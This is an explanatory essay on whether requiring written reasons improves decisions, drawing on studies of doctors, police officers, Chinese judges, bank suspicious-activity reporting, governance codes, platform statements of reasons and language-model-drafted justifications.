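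The court later appointed a monitor to oversee the department's reforms, and the monitor's reports repeatedly found stops that officers had not documented. An officer who doesn't document a stop has no written reason to defend. Missing records could also distort the share of stops that appear to find a weapon. Suppose officers stop 200 people and find seven weapons, a rate of 3.5%. If they avoid 80 of the fruitless stops, the rate rises to seven in 120, or 5.8%. If they still stop all 200 people but leave those 80 stops out of the database, the recorded rate is also 5.8%, although they have detained just as many people for nothing.

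Mummolo judged it very unlikely that officers had produced the jump by manipulating the records. If, for example, officers had labelled fruitless weapon stops as something else, stops for other suspected crimes should have increased, but they fell too. The share of those stops in which officers found a weapon should also have dropped, but it barely changed. These are good tests for relabelled stops, but they are less useful for stops that officers never recorded. The monitor's findings came later, so they don't show how many stops went unrecorded in March 2013. They do suggest that a department should check its forms against an independent source, such as body-camera footage, before it trusts a better success rate.

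### Judges in China

Experiments with judges resemble a claims reviewer's situation more closely than studies of doctors or police officers do. A doctor can decline to prescribe and an officer can choose not to stop a suspect, but a judge has to decide each case.

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, ran three experiments with serving Chinese judges. In the first, he gave judges a stimulus designed to make them feel negatively about a defendant. Some had to write their reasons before deciding the case, while others decided straight away. The stimulus had significantly less influence on those who wrote first. This is better evidence for accuracy than the higher agreement found among auditors, because Liu measured the effect of something that should not have influenced the judges at all.

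As in the political-views experiment, the timing probably matters, because these judges wrote before they had a decision to defend.

In Liu's second experiment, making judges wait and deliberate before deciding had a similar effect to making them write. Perhaps writing helps mainly because it takes time. If so, an organisation could get much of the benefit by adding a delay before the "Deny" button becomes active. But a delay would leave no record for a supervisor or a patient, so it could serve only the first of the three aims of written reasons. It may also work less well in an office than in an experiment, since a reviewer with forty claims left could spend the delay on another case.

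The third experiment tested the opposite arrangement, in which judges delegated the writing, as some judges leave the drafting of opinions to their clerks. Delegating reinforced the judges' biases. Courts that let someone else draft the reasons may therefore be strengthening the judge's biases. The result also suggests that it matters who writes the reasons, not only whether the file contains them.

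Writing reasons can reduce bias without revealing the bias that remains. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, again found that factors outside the law could influence serving judges, who used a range of legal techniques to rationalise the biased results. Judges rarely reveal their real reasoning when they know that something improper has influenced them. An appeal court could therefore find such a judgment well argued and not detect the improper influence.

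Judges may also leave out respectable influences. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most have said in surveys that precedent plays little or no role in their work. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) gave judges a realistic case to decide, together with statutes and earlier decisions. The judges usually opened the earlier decisions first and spent more time on them than on the statutes. Precedent seemed to have a significant influence on what they decided, yet they rarely mentioned it. They had a motive to omit it because the rules did not accept it as a reason. If an insurer tells reviewers that a software score is never a sufficient reason for a denial, it should expect fewer reasons that mention the score, whether or not reviewers rely on it less.

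Knowing that people will read the reasons can also make judges write less. China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Learning How to Write Reasons for Judgment* describes judges who keep their reasons as short as possible because mistakes are easier to find in a longer text. It also says that many judges in the lowest courts are so used to writing brief judgments that they have largely forgotten how to present an argument. China's Supreme People's Court has called for fuller reasoning, and in 2014 it launched a website intended to make almost all judgments public. Publication gives a judge who is worried about criticism a reason to take more care, but also a reason to write less. Auditors who expected a review wrote longer justifications, so the effect of expecting a reader may depend on whether that reader penalizes thin reasons or only wrong ones.

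Having to write reasons could also make judges follow formal rules more closely. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, note that people expect this effect, partly because written reasons make judges more accountable. They add that earlier experiments on reason-giving focused on bias and did not examine cases where applying the rule seems unjust. This gap matters because following rules more strictly is clearly an improvement when it stops a judge from acting on a dislike of the defendant, but not when it denies a deserved exception. A reviewer who has to explain every approval may find it easier to apply a six-week physiotherapy rule than to defend an exception for a patient in severe pain.

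### Why the doctors and police officers responded

In both field cases, the writers could picture who might read their reasons, unlike someone writing for an unnamed auditor who might check a sample the following year. A colleague might open the patient's record at the next appointment, and the officer's supervisor received the notes at the end of the shift. A reader may matter less when the rule makes people think before they choose. In Liu's experiments, a period of deliberation alone had a similar effect on judges.

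The doctors also had to write a reason only when they prescribed an antibiotic, and the officers only when they stopped someone. As the earlier model predicts, that alone would have discouraged prescriptions and stops, even if writing had not made anyone think harder.

This one-sided push helped because the most common mistake was acting too often. Antibiotics were inappropriate for the diagnoses that triggered the alert, and more than 96% of weapon stops found no weapon. A similar rule could do harm where the usual mistake is failing to act. For instance, if doctors were missing cases of bacterial pneumonia, asking them to justify each antibiotic prescription might lead them to miss more.

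It also helped that doing nothing was an ordinary and respectable choice. Clinicians could suggest a cough remedy, and officers could keep walking. A claims reviewer has no real equivalent, because approving and denying the scan are both decisions, and somebody loses out if either is wrong. The closest option is to leave a difficult claim in the queue, which may suit the reviewer but not a patient in pain. If an insurer copied the New York order, reviewers might write better reasons for the denials they made and put off the ones they couldn't explain.

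In both field cases, an organisation that read only the written reasons would also miss mistakes made by not acting. A doctor who wrongly withholds an antibiotic writes no reason, and neither does an officer who ignores someone with a gun. To find possible mistakes of this kind, the pilot's researchers had to search for returning patients, and Mummolo had to look for signs in weapon finds and homicides.

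None of these cases involved an AI recommendation. The antibiotic alert was software, but it applied a fixed guideline to the diagnosis the clinician had entered, without assessing the individual patient. The police officers and judges had no software advising them. The results therefore can't show whether writing a reason makes people better at spotting a recommendation that is wrong for a particular case.

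## What does experience in banks and listed companies show?

The doctors and police officers could avoid writing a reason by not prescribing or not stopping anyone. A bank analyst has had to write whether they report a payment or judge it innocent, because reporting requires writing and regulators have often wanted to see why a bank didn't report. The two texts have different readers, and omitting each one carries different risks for the bank.

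### One alert, two possible texts

Suppose a restaurant deposits $9,400, $9,700 and $9,200 in cash on three successive days. US banks must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. Splitting a sum into smaller deposits to avoid that report is called *structuring* and is itself illegal. The bank's software flags the three deposits because each is just below $10,000.

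The alert is a recommendation to investigate, not to report. The analyst would close it if they found that the restaurant had banked similar sums after every busy weekend for two years, and had several times paid in more than $10,000 without trying to avoid the report. If the deposits went through three different branches and a teller remembered the owner asking how to avoid "the form", the analyst would escalate the case, and the bank would probably file a suspicious activity report.

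According to FinCEN, a bank must file a suspicious activity report if at least $5,000 is involved and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect, for example, that the customer is evading a reporting requirement. It generally has 30 days from first detecting the facts, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. In the report's narrative, the bank describes the activity and explains why it looks suspicious.

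| | Note on closing the alert | Narrative in a suspicious activity report |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "Deposits match weekend takings for past two years. Customer has also banked over $10,000 at a time." | "Customer split $28,300 between three branches in three days and asked a teller how to avoid the form." |
| Does US law require it? | No | Yes, if the bank has to report |
| Likely readers | The bank's own checkers and government examiners | Law enforcement, national security agencies and examiners |
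| If it is missing | Examiners may doubt that anyone investigated | The bank has not filed a complete report |

The restaurant's owner reads neither text. National Law Review's *SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communication* explains that a bank may not reveal to a customer that it has filed a report on them. Five US agencies clarified in September 2026 that banks can still discuss the underlying transactions, and can say that an account restriction may relate to suspected fraud. The owner might therefore get to explain the deposits, but could not challenge the narrative.

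### Why banks write defensively

*Defensive filing* means reporting activity mainly to avoid criticism for not reporting it. Banks often do this because they fear scrutiny if they don't file, according to *FinCEN Clarifies SAR Filing Expectations*, a client note from the consultancy BRG. The law firm King & Spalding argues in *FinCEN Relaxes Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements via Four New FAQs* that the extra reports make it harder for regulators and law enforcement to fight money laundering.

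Customers can suffer as well. Another law firm's note, WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), describes banks filing structuring reports on restaurants and small businesses that had legitimate reasons for their cash deposits. Some of these customers may have lost their accounts, because banks felt they were supposed to drop anyone they had reported many times.

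*Defensive documentation* means writing about a decision at length mainly to protect it from later criticism. WilmerHale says regulators' enforcement lawyers have second-guessed decisions not to report activity as suspicious unless the bank justified them exhaustively. Banks responded by spending heavily to explain why activity was not suspicious, with little benefit to law enforcement. All three firms sell advice to banks, so they may give more weight to banks' costs than to investigators' needs.

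The two habits are different responses to the same fear. A bank that worries about closing an alert can write a long note or file a report it doesn't believe in. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the choice might work. Suppose filing a report costs the bank 10 in staff time, a closure note costs *n*, and closing an alert that an examiner later says it should have reported costs *p*. If the chance of that criticism is *q*, the bank files when

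10 < n + pq, or q > (10 − n)/p

| | Cost of note (*n*) | Cost of criticism (*p*) | The bank files when *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short note, severe criticism | 1 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Long note, severe criticism | 6 | 200 | 2% |
| Short note, milder criticism | 1 | 50 | 18% |

If writing a closure note takes more work than filing a report, the bank files a report even when nobody could fault it for closing the alert. Requiring thorough reasons can therefore lead to more reports without making anyone more suspicious. This calculation leaves out the protection that a long note may give the bank, which is presumably why banks write long notes.

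A higher threshold spares more restaurants but also lets more criminals through, so the best threshold depends on how much investigators gain from each additional report.

### What the Treasury changed in 2025

The October 2025 guidance, under which US banks need not document a decision not to report, is meant to reduce the work of writing notes. FinCEN and the other regulators stated that their answers don't alter any legal requirement or create new supervisory expectations, so in their view banks had been writing notes that regulators never expected.

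US banks had good reason to expect examiners to ask for their written reasons for filing or not filing a suspicious activity report (SAR). The examiners' manual comes from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank regulators coordinate their inspections. CLA's *AML Software and SAR Decision Making* quotes an earlier passage from the manual saying that banks should document the specific reason for either decision. A 2024 copy of FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* tells examiners to check whether a bank has procedures for documenting decisions not to file.

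Something similar had happened with follow-up reviews. In 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, to save them from reporting it more often. FinCEN now says that people came to read this as a duty to review the customer again after each report, and that no such duty exists. Banks seem to start treating optional paperwork as compulsory quite easily when the people who inspect it can also punish them.

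The fullest public argument for dropping the notes is in *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley* (Hurley, 2025), a speech to a conference of money-laundering specialists three weeks before the guidance. Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for this area, said regulatory pressure had produced more and more reports of little use. He wanted examiners to judge how well a bank's whole programme captures suspicious activity, not whether it filed a particular report. "Every hour spent documenting a non-SAR is an hour not spent protecting Americans," he said, using the abbreviation for a suspicious activity report. When FinCEN (2025) released the guidance, it likewise said it wanted to stop institutions from needlessly spending resources on work that does not help law enforcement, and that their feedback had informed its answers.

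Hurley's sentence about hours depends on two assumptions. The first is that writing the note does not improve the decision. That may be true of an exhaustive defence written after the analyst has decided, but it is less obviously true of one sentence that prompts the analyst to check the restaurant's past deposits. The second is that the bank will spend the saved hour on catching criminals. Hurley seems aware that it might not, because later in the speech he asks how to get chief executives to reinvest the savings and "not just pocket" them.

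He also wants to replace "subjective assessments of process" with objective measures of output. This moves away from the process accountability that made people search more thoroughly in the experiments Patil and colleagues reviewed. The old system may not have had this benefit, though, because an examiner who counts pages in a closure file is not really assessing how the analyst thought. Hurley suggests that examiners, too, have had incentives to use paperwork to protect themselves.

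The main objection to the guidance is that examiners may not follow it. Wipfli's *New SAR guidance*, another consultancy's advice, points to many public enforcement actions that ordered banks to document these decisions better. It adds that the manual tells examiners to sample a bank's decisions, check that they are supported and reasonable, and assess the documentation. Wipfli therefore warns banks against no longer recording these decisions or relying on vague notes such as "No SAR needed".

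Wipfli also thinks the regulators' recommendation of "a short, concise statement" implies that banks needn't record their reasoning at all. That reading seems too strong, because a short statement can still give reasons. The note about the restaurant's weekend takings is only two short sentences long, but a second person could check both against the account, unlike "No SAR needed".

The examiners' manual now carries a notice to use the October answers, and FFIEC plans to update the section on suspicious activity. An official from one of the bank regulators said that the agencies were assessing their examination procedures in response, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), a trade publication. The law firm Davis Polk thought it was not yet clear how examiners would apply the guidance on follow-up reviews, and the same doubt seems fair for closure notes. WilmerHale expects many banks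 to keep writing these notes anyway, partly to check their own analysts' work.

### The rule proposed in 2026

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a wider change to how the government supervises banks' defences against money laundering. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) still described the change as a proposal on 23 October. K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* notes that it doesn't revise the requirements for suspicious activity reports. However, the proposal would change what a bank risks by getting one decision wrong.

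The proposal separates *establishing* a programme from *maintaining* it. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to establish a programme a bank must design policies based on its risks, arrange independent testing, appoint a compliance officer and train its staff. To maintain it, the bank must carry out that design. Once a bank has properly established its programme, regulators generally could not take enforcement action or major supervisory action over its implementation unless the failure was "significant or systemic". Other bank regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a major supervisory action, except in urgent cases.

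Under such a rule, closing one alert without a good reason would probably be too small a failure to bring serious consequences. In the calculation above, this lowers *p*, which should lead banks to file fewer defensive reports. It also weakens their incentive to look carefully at a case that really is suspicious.

Under the proposal, banks would still have to document their money-laundering risks and keep a written programme, which the board or senior management must approve. More of the pressure to give reasons would therefore fall on the people who design the system, and less on the analyst who closes an alert. This could be an improvement if most errors come from bad design, such as software that never flags a certain kind of customer, because analysts can only give reasons for closing the alerts they receive.

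FinCEN's proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), says that the agency does not intend to permit "paper programs" that look compliant but do not detect crime. It gives the example of a bank that keeps treating a new type of customer as low-risk even though its own tests show that these customers are high-risk. Regulators should not consider that bank's programme reasonably designed, however well it is written.

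However, the proposal is also meant to stop examiners and auditors from substituting their own subjective judgment for the bank's. This should reduce the second-guessing that led to defensive documentation, but it might also make it harder for examiners to reject weak reasons, since deciding that a reason is weak usually takes judgment.

In its comments on the proposal, Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, supports the goal of directing effort towards higher risks and agrees that banks should not face major enforcement over minor paperwork. But it fears that regulators would struggle to act against a bank whose programme is "polished" on paper but fails in practice. It argues that banks often miss corrupt money because staff ignore warning signs or close alerts too quickly, not because the bank lacks a policy. It wants regulators to treat a pattern of smaller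 failures as significant if together they seriously weaken the bank's ability to spot crime.

FDD (2026), a national security think tank, also warns that an undefined "significant or systemic" threshold could create an enforcement gap in the cases that matter most. The House Financial Services Committee (2026), by contrast, says in its letter that it is "deeply disappointed" that FinCEN left the dollar thresholds for reports unchanged, because it considers these outdated limits one cause of low-value reporting. The two complaints are compatible, because a government could raise the thresholds so that banks write fewer reports and still punish a bank that closes the remaining alerts carelessly.

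Who checks the work matters more when banks use software to do it. When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN would consider whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that show its programme is effective. Hurley thinks a team should be celebrated if its AI cuts false alarms and gets vital information to law enforcement faster. Transparency International U.S. replies, in effect, that banks can also use such tools to justify staff cuts or weaker human review. A drop in alerts could therefore reflect either fewer false alarms or less scrutiny.

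### What bank records can and can't show

None of this shows whether writing down a reason improves an analyst's decision. Neither Hurley's speech nor the October guidance cites a comparison between analysts who had to record reasons and analysts who didn't. The two sides could both be right about the paperwork. The case for dropping the notes is based on what banks say about their costs, and Wipfli's case for keeping them is based on what examiners have demanded.

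Counting reports before and after the guidance would not settle the matter. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 alerts, 30 of which involve real crime (these figures are invented).

| | Reports filed | Reports involving crime | Crimes missed | Share of reports involving crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 20 | 10 | 20% |
| After, if the bank drops only needless reports | 60 | 20 | 10 | 33% |
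| After, if it drops some useful reports too | 60 | 15 | 15 | 25% |

In both of the later cases, the bank files 40% fewer reports and a higher share of them are useful. But in the last row, it misses 50% more crimes. Transparency International U.S. asks FinCEN to state that a fall in reports or alerts is not, by itself, evidence of an effective programme. A bank can produce the same fall by making its software less sensitive.

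Missed crimes are the hardest to count, because a bank that closes an alert may never learn whether the money was linked to crime. By contrast, a New York officer who searched someone for a weapon knew within minutes whether the suspicion was correct, so Mummolo could measure the effect of the photocopying order.

Comparing reports before and after the guidance wouldn't isolate the effect of dropping closure notes either. The guidance also covered follow-up reviews and structuring reports, so any of the three changes could explain a later fall in reports. Banks could also keep their old rules, and those that dropped the notes may have differed from the rest in other ways.

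When examiners reopen a sample of closed alerts, they can see from the transactions on file that the deposits went through three branches. The analyst's note helps them tell whether the analyst overlooked the branches or noticed them and had an innocent explanation. That distinction matters for training, for blame, and for the legal question of what the bank knew or had reason to suspect. But a detailed note doesn't prove that the review was careful, especially if software drafted it.

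### Explaining a departure from a governance code

Listed companies in the UK and many other countries write a different kind of compulsory reason. *Comply or explain* requires a company either to follow each provision of a corporate governance code or to say publicly why it does not. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, for example, the chair should not normally stay in post more than nine years after joining the board. A company can keep its chair longer without a regulator's permission, but it must explain why to its shareholders.

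Here, companies justify disagreeing with a code rather than with software. The code gives every company the same advice, so some departures should be sensible. The explanation is meant to let shareholders distinguish those from self-serving ones.

A company that says keeping its chair is "in the best interests of shareholders" is giving a formulaic reason. It could instead say that the chair will stay until March to complete the sale of a division, and that another director is leading the search for a successor. Shareholders could then check in March whether the chair has left.

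As in the earlier model, the incentive is one-sided. A company that follows the code writes no explanation, so a board may replace a good chair just to avoid an argument. A high compliance rate would then be as ambiguous as the low override rate in Poland's job centres. A company also doesn't have to explain a director who counts as independent under the code but never challenges the chief executive.

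Shareholders are in a better position than bank customers because they can read the explanation, question the directors at a meeting, vote against them or sell their shares. How much influence this gives them depends on who owns the company. If one family holds 60% of the votes, the other shareholders can object to a poor explanation but can't outvote the family if it backs the directors.

Comparing companies' profits with the quality of their explanations would not show whether having to write an explanation changed a board's decision. Well-run companies may both explain themselves clearly and make more money. More profitable companies could also give worse explanations, if their boards feel little need to explain themselves because shareholders who are making money may not ask. Comparing drafts of a decision from before and after the board had to defend it would be better evidence, but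 boards rarely share those drafts.

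## Do people write real reasons, stock phrases or machine-drafted text?

A hospital doctor who overrides a medication alert has seconds to give a reason, whereas a company's board can spend weeks wording an explanation for its shareholders. Another alert may follow on the same prescription. Hospital software records large numbers of these overrides, so the records are good evidence of what people type when prompted for a reason.

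### What doctors type into override boxes

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined medication alerts issued at two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. The software produced about 4.4 million alerts, such as warnings that a patient was already taking a prescribed drug or was allergic to it. Doctors overrode 95% of them. To override an alert, a doctor had to pick a reason from a menu and was then prompted to type a reason in free text.

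Doctors entered free text for 13,461 overrides, or about 0.3%. Of these entries, 68% were nonsense such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The rest included vague appeals to authority, such as "allowed by doctor", and some real explanations. One doctor wrote that a patient was struggling with refills due at different times, so had received all the prescriptions that day.

The menu produced little more information. The most popular choice, at 43%, was "Physician approved override", which is true of any override by a physician. Another 38% of overrides carried the entry "No overridden reason selected", so doctors could meet the requirement without giving a reason. They also chose "Physician reviewed drug interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 drug interaction alerts, so at least 19,510 of those choices were for other kinds of alert. Some doctors may have considered a duplicate prescription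 an interaction, but others probably just clicked something that sounded right.

A poorly explained override was not necessarily a bad decision. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate, and they thought a fifth of the alerts should not have appeared. Doctors on the wards received more than three alerts for every drug they ordered, and someone who keeps seeing irrelevant warnings has little motive to write a thoughtful sentence about each one. However, of the 37 overrides they checked that involved a newly recorded drug allergy, the pharmacists judged only 16 appropriate. "Physician approved override" fits the dangerous overrides as well as the sound ones, so a supervisor could not have used it to tell them apart.

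*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) sampled 496 overrides of serious drug-interaction alerts in US primary care, eight from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Clinicians had to choose a coded reason, and those who chose "Other" were supposed to explain why in a text box. They did so for 18 overrides, or 3.6% of the sample, and left the box empty for another 80.

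Most of the 18 explanations were useful. For example, some clinicians wrote that the patient no longer took one of the drugs. The researchers checked the medical notes in the 80 cases where the box was empty and found a possible reason in 70. The clinicians may have had good reasons and seen no point in typing them twice, but the researchers could only infer what those reasons were.

The coded reasons had a different weakness. The most common one, "Will monitor as recommended", was a promise, and when Slight and colleagues followed up 121 appropriate overrides with that reason, they found that the clinician had completed the monitoring in only 43. A supervisor who read only the override records would have believed that all 121 patients were being monitored. Many of the clinicians may have intended to do the monitoring and then forgotten. The promise was at least specific enough to check,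 unlike "Physician approved override".

Clinicians wrote more when they faced fewer alerts. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. It appeared 1,243 times in a year across 15 clinics. To get past it, clinicians had to accept the advice, defer it or choose a reason for overriding it. They overrode it 742 times and added 98 free-text comments, a rate of about 13%. The alert's rarity is a plausible explanation for the higher rate, but the settings and alerts differed too much between studies to confirm it.

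Many of these comments contained something a colleague could check, such as "angioedema to ACE!", which records a dangerous swelling reaction to the type of drug the alert recommended. One was just the letter "x". Another read "Never met him yet. This field is too early." The alert appeared as soon as the clinician opened the patient's record, before the appointment had started, so it prompted the clinician for a reason before they had the evidence to form one.

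Clinicians could defer the alert without giving a reason, and they did so 182 times. In 18 of those cases, they deferred it again at a later visit. Samal and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have been short of time, or may have used deferral to avoid giving a justification.

Compulsory entries can also be accurate. In *Evaluation of the accuracy of a mandatory indication field*, Papanikolla, Bursua and colleagues (2023) checked a field in which prescribers at a Chicago medical centre had to state the infection for every outpatient antibiotic. In a random sample of 350 prescriptions, 92.5% of the entries matched the infection in the patient's notes. In another 2.9%, the prescriber typed the right infection under "other" although the menu had a suitable option.

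Filling in this field was much easier than writing a justification. The prescriber already knew what they were treating, and for most infections they only had to tick a box, without explaining why an antibiotic was the right treatment. An entry of "acute bronchitis" could match the notes exactly and the prescription could still be unnecessary, like those in the antibiotic trial. A match also shows only that two records agree, and the same person may have written both.

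Even so, the result suggests people will fill in a compulsory field honestly when the question is short and the answers fit. Half of the 16 outright errors involved confusing urinary and genital tract infections, so the centre reworded those options. Papanikolla and colleagues also describe an earlier hospital study in which prescribers chose "other" for 41% of orders, usually because the menu lacked the true reason.

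### Reasons by the million

Online platforms issue too many statements of reasons for people to write each one individually. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) analysed 131 million statements that very large platforms filed under the EU's Digital Services Act over ten days in November 2023, or about 150 per second. Google Shopping filed more than half of them.

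Platforms relied on their own terms of service in 99.8% of the statements and on the law in 0.2%. The Commission's form had 33 fields about the content of a decision. Ten of these took free text, and only one of the ten, the field for facts and circumstances, was compulsory in every statement. Kaushal and colleagues conclude that the form leaves platforms a lot of discretion over how much they reveal.

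In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) read 25 statements from 25 platforms to see how they use that discretion. The law requires a platform to say which rule the content broke and why the content falls under it. In 18 of the statements, no free text explained why. For instance, "This listing breaches our counterfeit policy" names a rule but doesn't tell a seller who believes the goods are genuine why the platform disagrees.

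This is a small sample from a database of billions. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its work, with no independent second coder. The count rises from 18 to 24 under a stricter reading that he adopted partway through, so the result depends heavily on what one accepts as an explanation. Users may also have received fuller messages than the public copies.

Some of the vagueness may come from the form. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compares the database's categories with the rules in platforms' own terms and conditions. The two seem to cover partly different subjects, and the catch-all category overlaps with more specific ones. The paper suggests that platforms' heavy use of catch-all categories may be due in part to this poor design as well as to unwillingness, but it doesn't establish how much each contributes. Its analysis of the terms relied on a classifier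 that agreed only modestly with a single human annotator. Still, the hospital prescribers who chose "other" had the same problem, and an organisation whose staff give vague reasons should probably check whether its form offers better options.

### When a template is a good reason

Repeated wording is sometimes accurate. Papaevangelou and Votta found that platforms enforced the vast majority of the decisions they studied automatically and uniformly across Europe. If a platform uses one rule to remove 10,000 copies of the same counterfeit listing, it should give the same reason each time, because varied wording would falsely suggest that the cases differed.

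The same applies to people. If two patients claim for the same scan and neither has had physiotherapy, the insurer should give both the same reason. If the reasons differed, either patient could fairly suspect that the reviewers were making up reasons as they went along.

A more useful question than how often a sentence appears is how many cases it could describe. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 scans (the figures are invented):

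| Reason | Denials that carry it | Denials it could describe |
|---|---|---|
| "Does not meet guideline for medical necessity." | 600 | All 1,000, as far as a reader can tell |
| "The guideline requires six weeks of physiotherapy; the file records none." | 380 | 370 |
| "The guideline requires six weeks of physiotherapy; the file records two sessions, on 3 and 10 March." | 1 | 1 |

The second sentence is a template, but an auditor could check it against the files. Searching all 380 for physiotherapy records would turn up the ten where a reviewer used the sentence wrongly. The auditor can't check the first sentence this way, because testing it would mean deciding each claim again. Only the first sentence is formulaic text by the definition used here.

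Templates still carry a risk, because a ready-made sentence is easy to attach to a case it doesn't fit. That may be how the ten errors arose. A reviewer who had to describe the physiotherapy in their own words might have looked for it.

### When software writes the reason

A language model, the kind of AI that generates text, can remove the need to choose between a template and original writing. It could fill the reason box for the back scan as follows:

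1. The claims system gives the model the recommendation ("Deny: no physiotherapy on file"), the guideline and the claim form.
2. The model generates a paragraph: "The guideline requires six weeks of physiotherapy before a scan of the lower back. The file contains no record of physiotherapy. The claim therefore does not meet the guideline."
3. The system puts the paragraph in the "Reason" box.
4. The reviewer clicks "Deny", and the system saves the record.

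The paragraph is clear, names the rule and applies it to this patient. But it is wrong, because the model drafted it from the recommendation and never received the letter on page nine. The text would be the same whether the reviewer had read the whole file and missed the letter or had read nothing.

This weakens the text as evidence. Writing a specific reason used to require some knowledge of the file, so a reader could treat it as a sign of care. Suppose that half of an insurer's reviewers check the file properly. Those who check write a specific reason 80% of the time, and those who don't manage it 10% of the time. The chance that a specific reason came from someone who checked is then

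(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

If software drafts a specific reason for everyone, both rates become 100% and the chance falls to 0.5, which is no better than guessing without opening the record.

Machine-drafted reasons can also bias decisions toward the software's recommendations. If the software drafts reasons only for its own recommendations, accepting one takes no effort, while overriding it still means writing. In the earlier model of overrides, this has the same effect as requiring reasons only for overrides, even if an insurer's rule requires them for every decision.

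### Do machine-written explanations increase deference?

When the reasons box already contains a machine-written draft, the reviewer reads an argument for the recommendation before confirming it. Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington tested the effect of reading such arguments in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). They asked 228 people to screen 48 proposals submitted to a global health competition. Only 72 of the screeners were experts, and most of the others were business undergraduates, although press accounts describe them all as experienced.

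The screeners decided whether each proposal should go forward while a countdown of two and a half minutes ran. They worked with no help, with a recommendation from GPT-4 alone, or with a recommendation and a written rationale, which the researchers call a narrative. Each screener worked under two of these three conditions, in random order.

GPT-4 could recommend rejection on objective criteria, which concern checkable facts, or on subjective ones, which call for judgment. This distinction turned out to matter:

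| GPT-4's recommendation | Screeners who decided the same way without seeing it | Who agreed after seeing only the recommendation | Who agreed after also seeing the narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on objective criteria | 59% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The last two rows show why secondary accounts of the study disagree. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post, puts agreement at roughly 75% with or without a narrative. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that explanations increased deference. The narrative raised agreement by only two points across all recommendations, but by about 12 points for rejections on subjective criteria, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). It influenced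 experts as much as everyone else.

So the narrative had its effect where screeners had no fact to check it against, as might happen with claims that depend on what is "medically necessary".

Agreeing more often with GPT-4 would be good if GPT-4 was right. The researchers judged quality by comparing the screeners' decisions with those of an expert panel. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that people did better with either kind of AI help than without it, but that the narrative brought no improvement over the bare recommendation. Wright's article, published in September 2026, quotes a newer version, which found that bare recommendations improved decisions but narratives did not. In that version, narratives also led people to reject substantially more proposals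 that the panel would have advanced. The versions seem to disagree about whether people with narratives did better than people with no help, but in neither did the narrative beat the recommendation alone.

Another experiment produced similar evidence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that narratives made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions but did not substantially change the accuracy of their decisions, however persuasive the text was. There were early signs that the most persuasive narratives made decisions worse.

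The competition screeners selected a criterion when they rejected a proposal, but they never had to write reasons. The experiment therefore shows how reading a machine's argument affects people, but not whether having to sign it as their own would make them more careful. It might, if they expected someone to question them about it.

Lane and colleagues also warn that a model's narrative is a plausible story that fits its recommendation, and gives no real insight into how the model produced it. If a reviewer accepts the narrative unread, the file may contain a well-written reason that describes neither what the reviewer thought nor how the model worked.

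### What drafts can improve

Machine drafts should be compared with the reasons people actually write, which at the Saudi hospitals included "CCCC". A draft is written in sentences, and it can turn a reviewer's "Fails G4.2(b), PT < 6w" into something a patient understands. It can also help a careful reviewer who writes slowly or is working in a second language.

Machine-drafted reasons may also be more complete. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) is about using language models to help people report illegal content to platforms. It includes scales for rating people's explanations from 1 to 5. One scale measures how many of the required legal elements an explanation covers, another whether it is accurate and proportionate, and a third how deep its reasoning is. A model given the list of required elements can easily include them all, whereas a tired person may forget one.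 But a rater could give full marks to an explanation that its supposed author had never read.

The source of the draft also matters. If a reviewer reads the file, writes a rough note and has software tidy it up, the rough note shows what the reviewer relied on, provided the system keeps it. A draft based on the recommendation only repeats the recommendation. A model could also draft from the complete file, and might then mention the letter on page nine and alert the reviewer to the conflict. That would be a real improvement, but if an insurer's software can read the complete file, it should probably do so before recommending a denial.

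### Telling real reasons from empty ones

The simplest automatic checks catch very little. Brandes tested the automatic check for a record format he had designed on 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records, each version with a single defect. The check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also passed a record in which the claim, the rule and the route for a challenge were all blank. Brandes planted the defects himself, so the results don't show how often real records contain them. He argues that software can check whether a record has the right parts, but a reader has to judge whether the answers are specific enough to use, and nobody can confirm from the record alone that it is true.

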